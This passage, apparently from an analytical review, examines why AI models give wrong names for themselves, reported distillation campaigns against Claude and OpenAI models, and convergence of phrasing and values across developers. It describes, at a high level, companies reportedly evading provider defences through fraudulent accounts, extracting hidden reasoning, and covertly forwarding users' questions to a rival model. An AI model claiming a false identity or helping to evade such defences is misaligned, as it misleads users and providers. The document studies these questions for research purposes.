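The results by language fit the base-rate account. Mismatches were rarest in English and most common in Japanese. Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models often gave wrong names in Korean, Russian and Spanish but never in Chinese, as one would expect if Alibaba trained them to give their name in Chinese and neglected the other three languages. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 gave wrong names only in Chinese. Claude models sometimes claimed to be Qwen when asked in Chinese, and DeepSeek when asked in Russian.

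Most wrong answers named ChatGPT or Claude. Moonshot AI's Kimi K2, its September 2025 update and Kimi K2.5 were unusually consistent, claiming to be Claude in 95 to 100 per cent of their wrong answers. The post-trained versions of OLMo claimed to be ChatGPT about as consistently. Perceptron Mk1 seems to have had no settled name. It gave a wrong name in 88 per cent of its answers, but it claimed more than a dozen identities, none of which accounted for half of its claims.

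The sweep also included leading questions of the form "Are you X?", with ten real names and three invented ones as a control. Models agreed most often to being Qwen, then Claude, ChatGPT and DeepSeek. Almost none agreed to being Llama or Mistral. A general tendency to agree with the user cannot explain this pattern, because it would produce similar rates for every name. People often write about Llama, but usually as a model to download and run, and the web may contain few transcripts in which an assistant introduces itself as Llama.

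Some of the differences came from the service hosting the model. Claude Opus 4.8 gave the wrong name for itself significantly more often through Google's cloud service than through Anthropic's own API, while its rate through Amazon's service matched that of Anthropic's API. Small differences between models may therefore reflect how a company hosts them as well as how their developers trained them.

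### Whether a wrong name means a copied model

A chatbot that calls itself ChatGPT might be ChatGPT resold under another label, or a model fine-tuned from the same weights. To test for this, Li and colleagues asked 27 models questions from a set of 77, stopping as soon as a model gave one confused answer. Seven models (25.93 per cent) gave confused answers about matters such as their name, maker or abilities. The paper's counts are sometimes inconsistent, with two confused proprietary models in the text and three in a table.

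They then compared how the confused models write. Each model answered questions from HC3, a collection of human and ChatGPT answers to the same questions, and the researchers counted how often it used nouns, verbs and other parts of speech. One of their measures was the Euclidean distance between two models' frequencies,

d(p, q) = √ Σ (pᵢ − qᵢ)²

where pᵢ and qᵢ are the frequencies of part of speech i in the two models' answers. Two versions of OpenAI's old GPT-2 model were only 0.9 apart. Some models from different companies also looked alike, including DeepSeek and Yi-34B, but their similarity varied when the researchers changed the questions. The confused models differed clearly from the models they claimed to be. Li and colleagues concluded that the wrong names were hallucinations, meaning fluent false statements, and did not come from reuse or replication.

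The comparison is good evidence against resold or lightly altered weights, because a relabelled ChatGPT should write like ChatGPT, but it has almost no power to detect contamination. Suppose 22 per cent of the words in human text and 25 per cent of those in ChatGPT's text are nouns. If 1 per cent of a corpus is ChatGPT text, the corpus average rises from 22 to 22.03 per cent, which is far too small a change for this test to detect. Yet that 1 per cent would contain a great many statements that the speaker is ChatGPT, from which a model could learn to call itself ChatGPT.

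The term "hallucination" also describes the error without explaining where the wrong name comes from. On the base-rate account, it comes from the training text. Li and colleagues themselves describe contamination when they warn that pretraining data contain references to other models.

They recommend identity fine-tuning partly because none of their four fine-tuned models was confused about its identity. But all four were variants of Meta's Llama 2, and if the true rate of confusion were 26 per cent, a sample of four would include no confused models 30 per cent of the time. iFlytek's Spark is a better example of a developer fixing the problem. By the time Li and colleagues tested it, Spark answered every identity question with the same sentence giving its own name and maker.

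### Accusations of distillation

The other common explanation for a wrong name is that the developer trained the model on answers from a rival's model. Two American companies have publicly accused Chinese developers of this, citing account records rather than what the models call themselves.

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused three companies of generating over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed more than 13 million to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. Anthropic linked the accounts to the companies through network addresses, request metadata and information from industry partners. Most of the traffic it described consisted of requests for coding, tool use and step-by-step reasoning.

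In the same month, OpenAI sent a memo to a US House committee accusing DeepSeek of "ongoing efforts to free-ride" on American models (Taipei Times, 2026). According to The News, OpenAI said in the memo that accounts associated with DeepSeek employees had reached its models through third parties that hid the source of the requests. DeepSeek and its parent company did not immediately respond to Reuters.

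Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI*, published in September 2026, made further accusations. ThePrint reports that the largest campaign in the report came from operators Anthropic linked to Alibaba, which wanted to improve its Qwen models. The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* reports Anthropic's claim that Moonshot silently forwarded Kimi users' questions to Claude and displayed the answers as Kimi's, with almost 300,000 requests in one ten-day period. If so, some answers from "Kimi" came from Claude, and any that identified the model as Claude would have been correct. Anyone can rule out such forwarding for a model with public weights, such as Kimi K2, by running it on their own machine.

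According to The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Accuses Chinese Models Moonshot & DeepSeek Of Secretly Routing Claude Data*, Anthropic also alleged that SenseTime's training data included Claude transcripts bought from outside vendors. A company that buys dialogues this way may not know which model wrote them, so the practice falls between deliberate distillation and contamination.

On 30 September, OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* described an attempt to extract its models' hidden reasoning. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign* reports that the campaign involved 16,000 requests from more than 4,000 users, and that OpenAI connected a core group to Moonshot. OpenAI said the attempts did not necessarily succeed.

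Moonshot denied in July that it had created its Kimi K3 model by distillation, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said then it was too early to tell. Shen (2026), in *AI experts blast US claims of 'IP theft' by Moonshot's Kimi K3*, reports that researchers pointed to a lack of evidence for the claim. After US agencies named six Chinese developers in an advisory in September, Moonshot declined to comment, according to The Straits Times' *China says US accusations of AI theft are 'groundless'*. China's Ministry of Commerce called the accusations groundless. Chen and Li (2026), in *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*, report that the ministry described distillation as a neutral technique that American companies use too.

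The accusers have commercial reasons to make these claims, and Anthropic used its February post to argue for export controls on chips. International Business Times UK's *DeepSeek and Moonshot AI Accused of Copying GPT-6 Astra Capabilities* reports that nobody has independently published server logs, account records or training data for the most recent allegations. Even if the account records are accurate, they show only that a company collected a rival's answers, not which of its models it trained on them.

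### Does consistency separate the two explanations?

A model that picked up other assistants' names from contaminated web data should give a mix of names that reflects how often each appears on the web and changes with the language, whereas a model distilled from one teacher should give that teacher's name in every language. By this reasoning, the fact that Kimi consistently identifies itself as Claude suggests distillation, while the fact that Claude occasionally identifies itself as Qwen or DeepSeek suggests contamination.

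The inference is stronger for Kimi than for OLMo, because ChatGPT was for a time almost the only assistant on the web. A model whose corpus came mostly from that period could learn to say "ChatGPT" consistently from contamination alone. Claude has probably never been so dominant. For 95 per cent of a model's mismatches to be claims to be Claude at a temperature of 0.7, the model would have to give "Claude" about 89 per cent of the underlying probability if ChatGPT were the only rival, and a little less if several names shared the rest. Claude seems very unlikely to account for nearly nine in ten AI self-introductions in any large web corpus, though nobody has published the count.

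However, a model can exaggerate small differences in its data. In the persona account, post-training dialogues select one character, and the model takes that character's name. If Moonshot's dialogues happened to resemble Claude's manner more than ChatGPT's, the model might call itself Claude even though ChatGPT was the more common name in its data. Transcripts from a data vendor could have the same effect. Consistent use of one name therefore suggests that text from one assistant was concentrated at some stage of training, but it does not identify the stage or show that the developer intended it.

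Anthropic's figures allow a rough comparison between companies. Anthropic attributes over twenty times as many Claude exchanges to Moonshot as to DeepSeek, and Kimi calls itself Claude while DeepSeek-V3 calls itself ChatGPT. MiniMax, which has the largest total in that disclosure, would be the obvious third case, but the sweep that used 56 queries per model excluded its models because every available host added a hidden prompt. The 23 million later exchanges that Anthropic attributes to Moonshot took place from May through July 2026, too late to have influenced Kimi K2, which Moonshot released in 2025.

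OLMo's public data allow a direct check. Šekrst's rates for the phrase "as an AI language model" imply roughly 1,600 to 1,900 occurrences in OLMo 2's example dialogues, more than twice as many as she found in the far larger stand-in for its pretraining corpus. Because the dialogues come last in training and are written in the assistant's voice, they are the more likely source of OLMo's claims to be ChatGPT, although the phrase is only a proxy for the name. Counting "ChatGPT" in both datasets would be a simple improvement.

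A change of teacher model would also help show whether the wrong names come from distillation or from web contamination. International Business Times UK summarises a report, based on anonymous sources, that DeepSeek and Moonshot relied heavily on outputs of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra for their latest models after Anthropic tightened its defences. If that is true and the names come from distillation, new Kimi models should begin to call themselves ChatGPT. Contamination would not cause a sudden switch, because the mixture of names on the web changes much more slowly. Neither result would appear if Moonshot trained the model to give its own name reliably.

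The most direct test would be whether a base model already continues an assistant's introduction with "I am Claude", but neither sweep compares a base model with the assistant trained from it.

### What a borrowed name implies about values

A model can learn another assistant's name much more easily than its opinions. A few thousand examples of an assistant introducing itself can teach a model to say "I am ChatGPT", even if none of them mention abortion, honesty or animal welfare. The name is also much easier to remove. Spark stopped giving OpenAI's name after iFlytek corrected it, but the correction would have left in place any other habits Spark had learned from ChatGPT. A model may therefore have absorbed a good deal from an earlier assistant even if it gives the right name, or little besides the name if it gives the wrong one.

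The subject of the borrowed text also affects what a model learns from it. The exchanges that Anthropic attributes to Moonshot and MiniMax were mostly about programming and using software tools, so they could pass on how Claude explains code without many of its moral views. One category of DeepSeek's requests was political, but Anthropic says that DeepSeek asked Claude for censorship-safe alternatives to questions about dissidents and party leaders. Anthropic believes that DeepSeek wanted to train its own models to steer away from those subjects. If so, DeepSeek used Claude's text to teach its models political caution, and they would differ from Claude on exactly those questions. Anthropic says that DeepSeek also used Claude as a rater, which can pass on Claude's preferences without leading a model to call itself Claude.

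Still, if the persona account is right, a model's use of the wrong name is some evidence about its values, because a model that has learned to speak as ChatGPT should lean towards ChatGPT's other traits. Researchers could test this in DeepSeek-V3, which called itself ChatGPT in some samples and DeepSeek in others, by asking it the same moral questions after each kind of introduction. A difference would show that the model associates particular views with each name, but not which views it holds when its name never comes up, which is how most people use it.

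Comparing different models avoids that difficulty. If models that call themselves by another assistant's name also tend to share its values, Kimi K2 should agree with Claude on moral questions more than equally capable models that never claim to be Claude, and OLMo should likewise agree more with ChatGPT. The comparison would need to account for how much all assistants agree anyway. Claude Opus 4.8 is a harder case because it gives wrong names only in Chinese. If its moral views also moved towards Qwen's in Chinese, the cause could be text that Qwen wrote or the Chinese human writing that both models learned from.

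## Shared phrasing and shared answers across developers

Most models rarely misidentify themselves, but assistants from different companies often sound alike. Users complain of the same habits across products, such as em dashes, lists with bold headings, sentences of the form "it's not just X, it's Y", and heroines called Elara. Pew measured a few of these habits across the web by counting em dashes and words such as "delve", but nobody can tell which assistant wrote which page. Sending the same request to many models gives a cleaner comparison.

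*Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) compared responses from more than 70 models. Asked to describe a collection of slim phone cases, DeepSeek-V3 and OpenAI's GPT-4o both used the phrases "Elevate your iPhone with our" and "with bold, eye-catching". Two of Alibaba's Qwen models wrote the same motto for a self-help page, beginning "Empower Your Journey". This match is less surprising than the overlap between DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o, because the Qwen models share a developer.

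### Answers to open-ended requests

Jiang and colleagues took 100 requests from a set of about 26,000 that they had filtered from WildChat, the public logs of ChatGPT conversations. None of the requests has a single right answer. The main analysis covers 25 models, each of which answered every request 50 times. The researchers converted each answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the text's meaning, and compared pairs of answers by cosine similarity:

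cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

The score is close to 1 for texts that mean nearly the same thing and close to 0 for unrelated ones. When one model answered the same request repeatedly, its answers had an average similarity above 0.8 in 79 per cent of cases. Answers from different models were almost as similar, with averages between 0.71 and 0.82 depending on the pair. The average for DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o was 0.81. Jiang and colleagues mention contamination from synthetic data and shared data pipelines as possible causes, but they did not test either.

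The choice of requests may favour agreement, because a developer who trained on WildChat would have trained on ChatGPT's answers to these or very similar requests. Repeating the measurement with unpublished requests would show how much this affects agreement.

A similarity of 0.8 is also hard to interpret without knowing how similar two independent answers would be. Jiang and colleagues compared their scores with those of answers to different requests, about 0.1. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, object that any two sensible answers to the same request will share a subject, a vocabulary and a rough length. Using answers from 43 of the original models, they measured the similarity of pairs that responded to the same request with different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. The median was 0.70 when a language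 model sorted the answers by idea and 0.72 when a clustering algorithm did. Between 20 and 32 per cent of these pairs exceeded 0.8.

Some excess similarity remained. In the original study, 61 per cent of pairs of responses to the same request exceeded 0.8 even under a sampling method meant to increase variety, two to three times the rate for pairs with different ideas. Schaeffer and colleagues conclude that the published evidence does not establish a hivemind, but leave open whether one exists. The current version of *Artificial Hivemind* describes the comparison with unrelated requests as a reference for the scale, not a matched baseline.

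The two teams also disagree about the best-known example. Jiang and colleagues reported that 25 models' metaphors for time fell into two groups, one about rivers and a smaller one about weavers. Schaeffer and colleagues had a language model label the image in each answer. Rivers appeared in 80.5 per cent of 750 answers from 15 newer models. In the 2,150 answers they obtained from the original team, rivers appeared in 90.2 per cent and weaving in only 3.3 per cent. The models therefore had one dominant image and many rare ones, which is hardly less uniform than two groups. Time was among the least varied of the 12 subjects that Schaeffer and colleagues tried. Rewording the request to ask for startling imagery cut the most common idea's share of classifiable answers from 48 to about 35 per cent.

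Neither team measured how varied people's answers are. Schaeffer and colleagues ran a small pilot with crowdsourced writers but did not use it because they suspected that language models had written most of the submissions.

### One-word answers

One-word answers can be compared by checking whether the words match, which avoids the problem of interpreting embeddings. In *The One-Word Census*, Parikh (2026) asked language models to answer 96 prompts, such as "Name a tree", with a single word. The first two versions of the study covered 44 models. The October 2026 version covers 105, nearly all of which answered each prompt eight times.

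"Oak" made up 95 per cent of all answers to the tree prompt, "hammer" 95 per cent of the tools and "rose" 92 per cent of the flowers. In 28 of the 96 categories, one answer made up at least 80 per cent of the total. When the prompt was simply to pick a word, 46 per cent of the answers were "serendipity". Models that avoided the most common answer mostly agreed on the next choice. For example, "mustard" made up 91 per cent of the condiments other than ketchup. The one-word limit did not create the pattern, since "oak" still made up 95 per cent of answers when Parikh removed the limit and took the first tree that the model settled on in each reply.

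Parikh scored each model by how unexpected its answers were, given the answers of all the other models:

surprisal = −log₂ (share of the other models' answers that match)

An answer scores 1 bit if half of the other models' replies match it, and 3 bits if an eighth do. A small adjustment keeps the score finite when no other model gave the same answer. Averages ranged from 1.00 bit for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, the most conventional model, to 5.30 bits for Microsoft's Phi-4.

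Phi-4's results fit poorly with the claim that assistant text makes models alike. It was trained on a lot of synthetic text and had GPT-4 as a teacher, yet almost a third of its answers were ones that no other model in the study gave. It was still the most unusual model when Parikh asked for the single most likely answer each time, though its score fell to 3.32 bits. Textbook-style synthetic text may contain little that would teach a model which tree to name when asked for one.

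The major developers' models were about equally conventional, averaging 1.54 bits for leading American companies, 1.59 for Chinese ones and 1.56 for companies that sell mainly to businesses. Small open models averaged 2.33 bits, and models that hobbyists or small groups had tuned for a particular personality averaged 2.50. Similar averages do not show that American and Chinese models learned from each other, because models can reach the same common answers independently. Shared rare answers would be better evidence. Parikh found that models from one family shared more of them than their general habits predicted, but none of the 5,460 pairs stood out individually. With 96 prompts, the test had little power to detect sharing within a single pair, so it cannot show whether Moonshot's Kimi models, which call themselves Claude, also share Claude's rarer choices.

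If each generation of assistants passed on its favourite answers to the next, newer models should be more conventional. Across 58 models from six developers, surprisal fell with release order (rank correlation −0.27). When Parikh compared small models only with small ones and large models only with large ones, the correlation weakened to −0.12, which could easily be due to chance. Surprisal fell from 2.06 bits for OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo to 1.24 for its GPT-6.1 Sol, and it fell more steeply across Google's Gemini models. Claude models became more conventional up to the 4.x releases, but several later ones became less so, including Claude Sonnet 5.5 at 1.98 bits.

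GPT-3.5 Turbo, from the model generation behind the first ChatGPT, was the sixteenth most unusual of the 105 models. If later models had taken their shared answers from early ChatGPT, GPT-3.5 Turbo's answers should have been close to typical. This is only weak evidence against that explanation, because GPT-3.5 Turbo varied its answers more than recent models do, which raises its unusualness score even where its most frequent answer matches the common one.

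Post-training and settings at the time of use also affect conformity. DeepSeek's V3-0324 and V3.2 share a pretrained base but scored 1.61 and 3.23 bits. Among 25 models that let users turn off step-by-step reasoning, the average was 2.10 bits with reasoning off and 1.54 with the service's default setting. Reasoning made 22 of the 25 more conventional without any change to their weights.

### How similar models remain distinguishable

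Despite this agreement, a program can accurately identify which assistant wrote a text. In *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025) collected 11,000 answers from each of five assistants (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Grok-2, Gemini 1.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3). They trained a classifier on 10,000 answers from each and tested it on the rest. It identified the right assistant 97.1 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent for random guessing.

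Sun and colleagues then altered the texts and trained new classifiers on each altered version, to find out where the differences lie.

| What the classifier received | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Original answers | 97.1% |
| Answers translated into Chinese | 91.8% |
| Answers paraphrased by another model | 91.4% |
| Words in random order, without punctuation or formatting | 88.9% |
| Formatting only, such as bold text, headers and lists | 73.1% |
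| One-paragraph summaries | 58.1% |
| Letters in random order | 39.1% |

Word choice alone is nearly enough to tell the models apart. GPT-4o favoured "certainly", "such as" and "overall", while Claude preferred "according to the text" and "based on the text", and used "the" and "and" much less often than the others. GPT-4o put key points in bold, while Claude used plain lists. The result for translated text shows that the models also differ in what they include, since translation into Chinese by a single translator removes most of the original wording.

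The high accuracy does not mean that the models differ greatly. A classifier needs only small differences that recur, because it can add them up over a long answer. As an invented example, suppose a common word makes up 4 per cent of one model's text and 6 per cent of another's. In a 300-word answer, it would appear about 12 times in the first model's text and 18 in the second's, with a random spread of nearly 4 either way. The gap d is therefore about 1.6 times the spread. With k independent words of this kind,

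accuracy ≈ Φ(√k × d / 2)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. One such word identifies the author about 79 per cent of the time, and five do so 96 per cent of the time. The two models could still hold the same view on every subject.

Cosine similarity between embeddings barely detects a model's habits of phrasing, because an embedding mostly represents what a text is about. Schaeffer and colleagues found that answers to unrelated requests had a similarity of 0.111 when the same model wrote both and 0.109 when different models wrote them. A benchmark of open-ended requests can therefore show near-agreement between models that a trained classifier can tell apart almost perfectly. Neither result shows whether the models share moral views.

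Sun and colleagues also used the classifier to look for resemblances. After adding Phi-4, they left each of the six models out of training in turn and recorded which of the other five the classifier chose for its answers. It attributed 82.8 per cent of Grok's answers to GPT-4o, and most of Claude's and Gemini's as well. This would be expected if GPT-4o's style had spread to its competitors. But the classifier had to choose one of five models, and GPT-4o's style may simply be the most ordinary, so that answers without a distinctive style are attributed to it. Phi-4's answers mostly went to GPT-4o or DeepSeek-V3, so its writing resembles that of other assistants, although its choices of words for trees and tools made it the most unusual model in Parikh's study.

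The shared style can come from post-training. Sun and colleagues fine-tuned two base models, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B, on the same dialogues written by ChatGPT. A classifier's accuracy at telling the two apart then fell from 96.5 per cent to 59.8 per cent, where chance is 50 per cent. Imitation training copies style easily, so two assistants with very different pretraining can sound alike.

### GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3

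The closest match between companies appears in *Measuring Bias of Web-filtered Text Datasets and Bias Propagation Through Training* (Mansour and Heckel, 2024), which compared six assistants' responses to prompts from OpenHermes-2.5, a public fine-tuning dataset. A small classifier could tell every pair of assistants apart fairly well except GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3, where it was wrong 48.7 per cent of the time, about the same as guessing. A much larger classifier reduced that error to 30 per cent, still far above its error for the other pairs.

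How closely DeepSeek's answers resemble GPT-4o's depends on the prompts. Mansour and Heckel found the two models much easier to distinguish on two other public instruction datasets, Alpaca and UltraChat. Sun and colleagues, who used UltraChat prompts and the same type of large classifier, separated them with 97.2 per cent accuracy. Mansour and Heckel suggest that DeepSeek's fine-tuning data included GPT-4o's answers to OpenHermes prompts. To test whether this could cause the resemblance, they fine-tuned a small Qwen model on GPT-4o's answers to 30,000 OpenHermes prompts. On other prompts from the same dataset, accuracy in distinguishing the Qwen model from GPT-4o fell from 97.4 to 79.8 per cent.

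The test shows that distillation can produce such a resemblance, but not that DeepSeek used distillation. Still, it is hard to explain by contamination why the resemblance depends on one fine-tuning dataset, because ChatGPT text scattered across the web should make DeepSeek-V3 resemble GPT-4o on UltraChat prompts too. DeepSeek-V3 also calls itself ChatGPT in some answers, and GPT-4o answers in its post-training data could explain both the name and the style.

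### When convergence appears in training

GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 are a special case, and the wider agreement needs an explanation that does not depend on one dataset. Fortier and colleagues looked for when in training this agreement begins. They studied OLMo 3 and Tülu 3, two open model families whose developers publish a copy after each stage of post-training. OLMo 3 has its own pretraining, while Tülu 3 builds on Meta's Llama 3.1. Using the requests and similarity measure from *Artificial Hivemind*, they found that answers were already highly alike after supervised fine-tuning, with an average similarity above 0.7 for most requests. Preference optimization and reinforcement learning increased the similarity only slightly.

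This rules out preference optimization and reinforcement learning as the main source. However, the threshold of 0.7 is almost exactly the similarity that Schaeffer and colleagues measured between answers with different ideas, so the scores could partly reflect answers that share a subject but not ideas. These measurements also don't show whether fine-tuning created the convergence or brought out one that already existed in the base models, because base models don't follow instructions and can't take the same test.

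Parikh's one-word answers support the same timing without using embeddings. For OLMo 3.1 32B, average surprisal was 5.88 bits in the base model, 2.44 after supervised fine-tuning and 2.15 at the end of training. Much of the first drop came from the model learning to answer questions at all. To control for this, Parikh took the most common answers in each category, about six on average, and checked which one each base model assigned the highest probability. That answer matched the one other companies' models favoured in 56 to 68 per cent of categories, compared with 17 per cent by chance. For OLMo 3.1 32B, the share was 68 per cent both before and after fine-tuning.

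In several tests, Fortier and colleagues added a single metaphor per subject to a model's fine-tuning data. The effect depended on how often the model already used that metaphor. Its most common metaphor rose to between 48 and 92 per cent of answers, while its sixth most common reached only 1 to 12 per cent. In one of these tests, a fine-tuned Llama 3.1 model did not adopt a metaphor comparing time to a sandwich.

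They say in summary that fine-tuning can amplify convergence but not introduce it, which their own follow-up shows is too strong. When they repeated the implausible metaphor for time five to seven times in the data, the model learned it, even though those copies made up less than 1 per cent of the examples. The base model's preferences determine how much evidence fine-tuning needs, as the persona account's formula would predict for a low prior. A developer's post-training data could therefore install an opinion that pretraining had made unlikely, provided the data repeated it often enough.

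Their last experiment used base models with no fine-tuning. Given only the start of a sentence, such as "time is", Llama 3.1 8B produced varied images, including a rubber band and a worm. When the researchers put "Sure! Happy to help." before the same words, as an assistant might, the answers became much less varied. The table shows the most common image for each subject with this opening, among 100 answers from each model.

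| Subject | Llama 3.1 8B | OLMo 3 7B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | River, 87% | Thief, 85% | Thief, 76% |
| Doubt | Shadow, 51% | Shadow, 30% | Shadow, 37% |
| Language | Bridge, 21% | Bridge, 56% | Bridge, 43% |
| Nostalgia | Time machine, 30% | Blanket, 31% | Ghost, 16% |
| Hope | Light, 33% | Candle, 29% | Lighthouse, 34% |

Base models from three developers agreed on doubt and language, and nearly agreed on hope. The models had not yet been post-trained, so these preferences must come from pretraining. A few words in an assistant's voice were enough to elicit them.

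### Human commonplaces or assistant text

The base models could have learned these metaphors from early assistants or from people. Schaeffer and colleagues point out that the image of time as a river goes back to Heraclitus and is one of the most common in human language. "Time is a thief" is also an old saying. Putting three human clichés in the prompt, such as "Love is a battlefield", also narrowed the base models' answers, though less than the assistant's greeting did.

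The greeting's stronger effect could come from chatbot text or from human writing. The greeting probably leads the model to write like a helpful answerer, and in a corpus from after 2022 some helpful answerers are assistants. But the phrase also suits a teacher or a friendly person on a forum, who would be likely to offer a familiar metaphor rather than an odd one. Giving the same greeting to a base model whose corpus predates ChatGPT would help to separate the two sources.

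Qwen3 is weak evidence in the other direction, because it converged with less prompting than the other two models. Fortier and colleagues suggest that it may have seen more instruction-style text in pretraining. That text could have come from earlier Qwen models, which wrote part of its corpus. But this explanation is a guess based on one model, and it would point to the influence of Alibaba's own assistants more than ChatGPT's.

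Fortier and colleagues did not examine the pretraining corpora in detail. They mention a preliminary analysis in which an image's frequency in the corpus could not by itself predict convergence, and they leave the mechanism open. Parikh found a similar result with general word counts. The models' favourite answer was the most common word among the candidates in only 14 of 96 categories, and "serendipity" ranked 113th by frequency among the 122 words that models picked. Neither check establishes where the shared answers come from, because how often people write "oak" is different from how often they give it as an example of a tree, and neither study counted human and assistant text separately.

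Comparing models with people helps show what human text could explain. In surveys of American undergraduates from around 2004, 31 per cent named an oak first when they listed trees. Parikh found that the models' answers were more concentrated than the students' in 18 of 20 categories, with the top answer averaging 69 per cent for models and 36 per cent for students. In the 14 categories with full data, 92 per cent of the models' favourite answers were also given by at least one student, but the models' most common answer matched the students' in only five.

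Models trained only on human text could produce the extra concentration if training made them choose the most typical answer more often than people do. The mismatch in top answers is harder to explain this way. It might reflect the narrow group of students, the change in task from listing examples to naming one, or the twenty years between the surveys and the models. It might also reflect assistants' habits passing from one model to the next.

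"Serendipity" is the clearest candidate for a habit of that kind, and its history in OLMo points to post-training. The OLMo 3.1 32B base model never produced the word in 199 attempts, but after supervised fine-tuning it appeared in 14 per cent of answers. Parikh found the word in 395 of the 2.15 million fine-tuning examples. In some of these, a simulated tool returned a random word, most often "serendipity". The link is only a correlation, and the word's share had dropped to 2 per cent by the end of post-training. The two smaller related models in the study never produced it.

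Mansour and Heckel's method could be adapted to estimate how much assistant text a base model learned from. They trained a classifier to distinguish sources of pretraining text, such as books, code and web pages, and applied it to random text from base models trained on known mixtures. For most sources, the classifier's estimates were close to the true proportions. The adapted classifier would be trained to separate assistant text from human text, and its estimate would be rough. The method would work best on models with public corpora, where researchers could check the estimate against the data.

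## Shared values across developers

Shared opinions about lying, fairness or immigration matter much more than shared metaphors. Researchers have looked for both, and on most tests assistants from different companies rank values in a similar order. The measured similarity depends a good deal on how the researchers asked the questions.

### How researchers elicit values

No part of a model lists its values, so researchers infer them from choices. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, wrote 500 short descriptions of events, such as receiving a kayak or a 10 per cent fall in global poverty, and asked chat models which of two they would prefer. They repeated each question ten times and showed the options in both orders. They then fitted a Thurstonian model, a standard way of turning comparisons into a scale. It gives each outcome a utility that varies from answer to answer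 around a mean μ with variance σ², so that

P(model prefers x to y) = Φ( (μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)) )

where Φ is again the cumulative normal distribution. If the means differ by 1 and both variances are 0.5, the model picks x about 84 per cent of the time. The fit yields one mean per outcome, and the list of means is the model's utility vector. Such a list would mean little if the choices contradicted one another, but in the largest models fewer than 1 per cent of sampled triples formed a cycle (x over y, y over z, z over x).

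Moral-foundations tests are based on a psychological theory that traces most moral judgements to six concerns: care, fairness, loyalty, authority, sanctity and liberty. Jotautaitė, Phuong and colleagues (2025), in *From Stability to Inconsistency*, built 1,079 dilemmas, each offering one action per concern. A model's profile is the share of dilemmas in which it picks each concern's action.

Other researchers start from problems that people posted on Reddit. In *Knowing But Not Doing*, Huang, Qin and colleagues (2026) turned 3,000 posts asking for advice into 15,000 questions with four options each. Every option expresses one of the ten basic values in the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory, which include security, achievement and benevolence. In *Growth First, Care Second?*, Chen, Choi and colleagues (2026) used 5,728 dilemmas with two options each and had GPT-4o name the value behind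 each option.

Political questionnaires need the least preparation because they already exist for people. Researchers give a model the same statements a human test-taker would see, ask it to choose one of the allowed answers, and use the test's scoring to calculate its political position.

### Agreement between companies

Mazeika and colleagues compared models by the cosine similarity of their utility vectors, where high similarity means that two models rank the same events in much the same way. Models with higher scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam of general knowledge, resembled one another more. As scores rose, each model's utilities also differed less from those of the four models closest to it in score. The researchers call this utility convergence, and it held across model families. Parikh cites a values dashboard from the Center for AI Safety, where Mazeika works, that also shows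 near-identical rankings.

They suggest that the likely cause of the convergence is pretraining on overlapping data. They reason by analogy that because large models come to represent facts in similar ways, the models may also come to evaluate outcomes in similar ways. They did not test this. The models they list for most of the experiments are all chat models, so the convergence could equally have arisen in post-training.

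The choice of outcomes also favours agreement. The list includes an asteroid causing global devastation, which any system trained on ordinary human writing will rank below a gift of ten dollars. A few hundred comparisons this easy can produce a high similarity between models that disagree about every contested one. Mazeika and colleagues give some sense of scale by having Llama 3.3 70B answer as various American politicians. The utilities of the simulated Bernie Sanders and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez correlated at 0.98, while those of Sanders and Donald Trump, who are political opponents, still correlated at 0.13.

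The moral-foundations results look just as uniform. When Jotautaitė and colleagues offered the models all six actions at once, every GPT, Claude, Llama and Gemini model chose care and fairness most often and rarely chose sanctity or loyalty. They note that this roughly matches moral opinion in rich Western countries and suggest that the models learned it from training data. But GPT-4o wrote the dilemmas and graded them for quality, and the researchers acknowledge that it produced convincing care options more easily than sanctity ones. In the final set, care is properly represented in 1,068 dilemmas and sanctity in 803. Some of the shared preference may therefore come from how the test was made.

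Huang and colleagues found the closest agreement on record when they tested five American and five Chinese models. On the Reddit dilemmas, every pair of models had a correlation of 0.99 or 1.00 across the ten values, while pairs of human participants ranged from −0.79 to 0.98. Part of this difference comes from sample size, because each person answered about 107 questions and most models answered all 15,000. With 107 answers, the share of choices that go to one value has a random error of about 3 percentage points. If everyone had the same true profile, with a spread of 4 points between values (an invented figure), two people would correlate at only about 0.66 on average. Individual pairs would vary widely around that average, since each correlation covers only ten values. When participants met the same dilemma twice, with the options in a different order, they gave the same answer 69 per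 cent of the time. People certainly differ more than these models do, but by less than the study's correlations suggest.

In the same study, the average of the ten models correlated at 0.99 with the average of the 47 participants. If every assistant has learned roughly what the average person would choose, they will all resemble one another, whether or not any of them trained on text written by ChatGPT.

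*Do LLMs Have Values?* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) placed 106 models and about 95,000 respondents to the World Values Survey in one space built on Schwartz's ten values. Most models were further from their closest-matching country than the two most different human groups were from each other. This is compatible with the finding above, because a correlation depends on the order of values, while a distance also depends on their strength. Huang and colleagues likewise found that models ranked values as people do but gave them more extreme scores. The models' one-word answers were similarly more concentrated than people's.

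Zhang and colleagues describe a tight cluster of models at the edge of the human range, with small open models more scattered. The cluster is looser than this suggests, because in their table GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek's chat model match one of five human types, while Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 2.5 Pro and ByteDance's Doubao 1.5 match another. They also report that about half of 21 representative models varied less than the population of any country. That comparison is uneven because it sets one model's repeated answers against those of thousands of different people.

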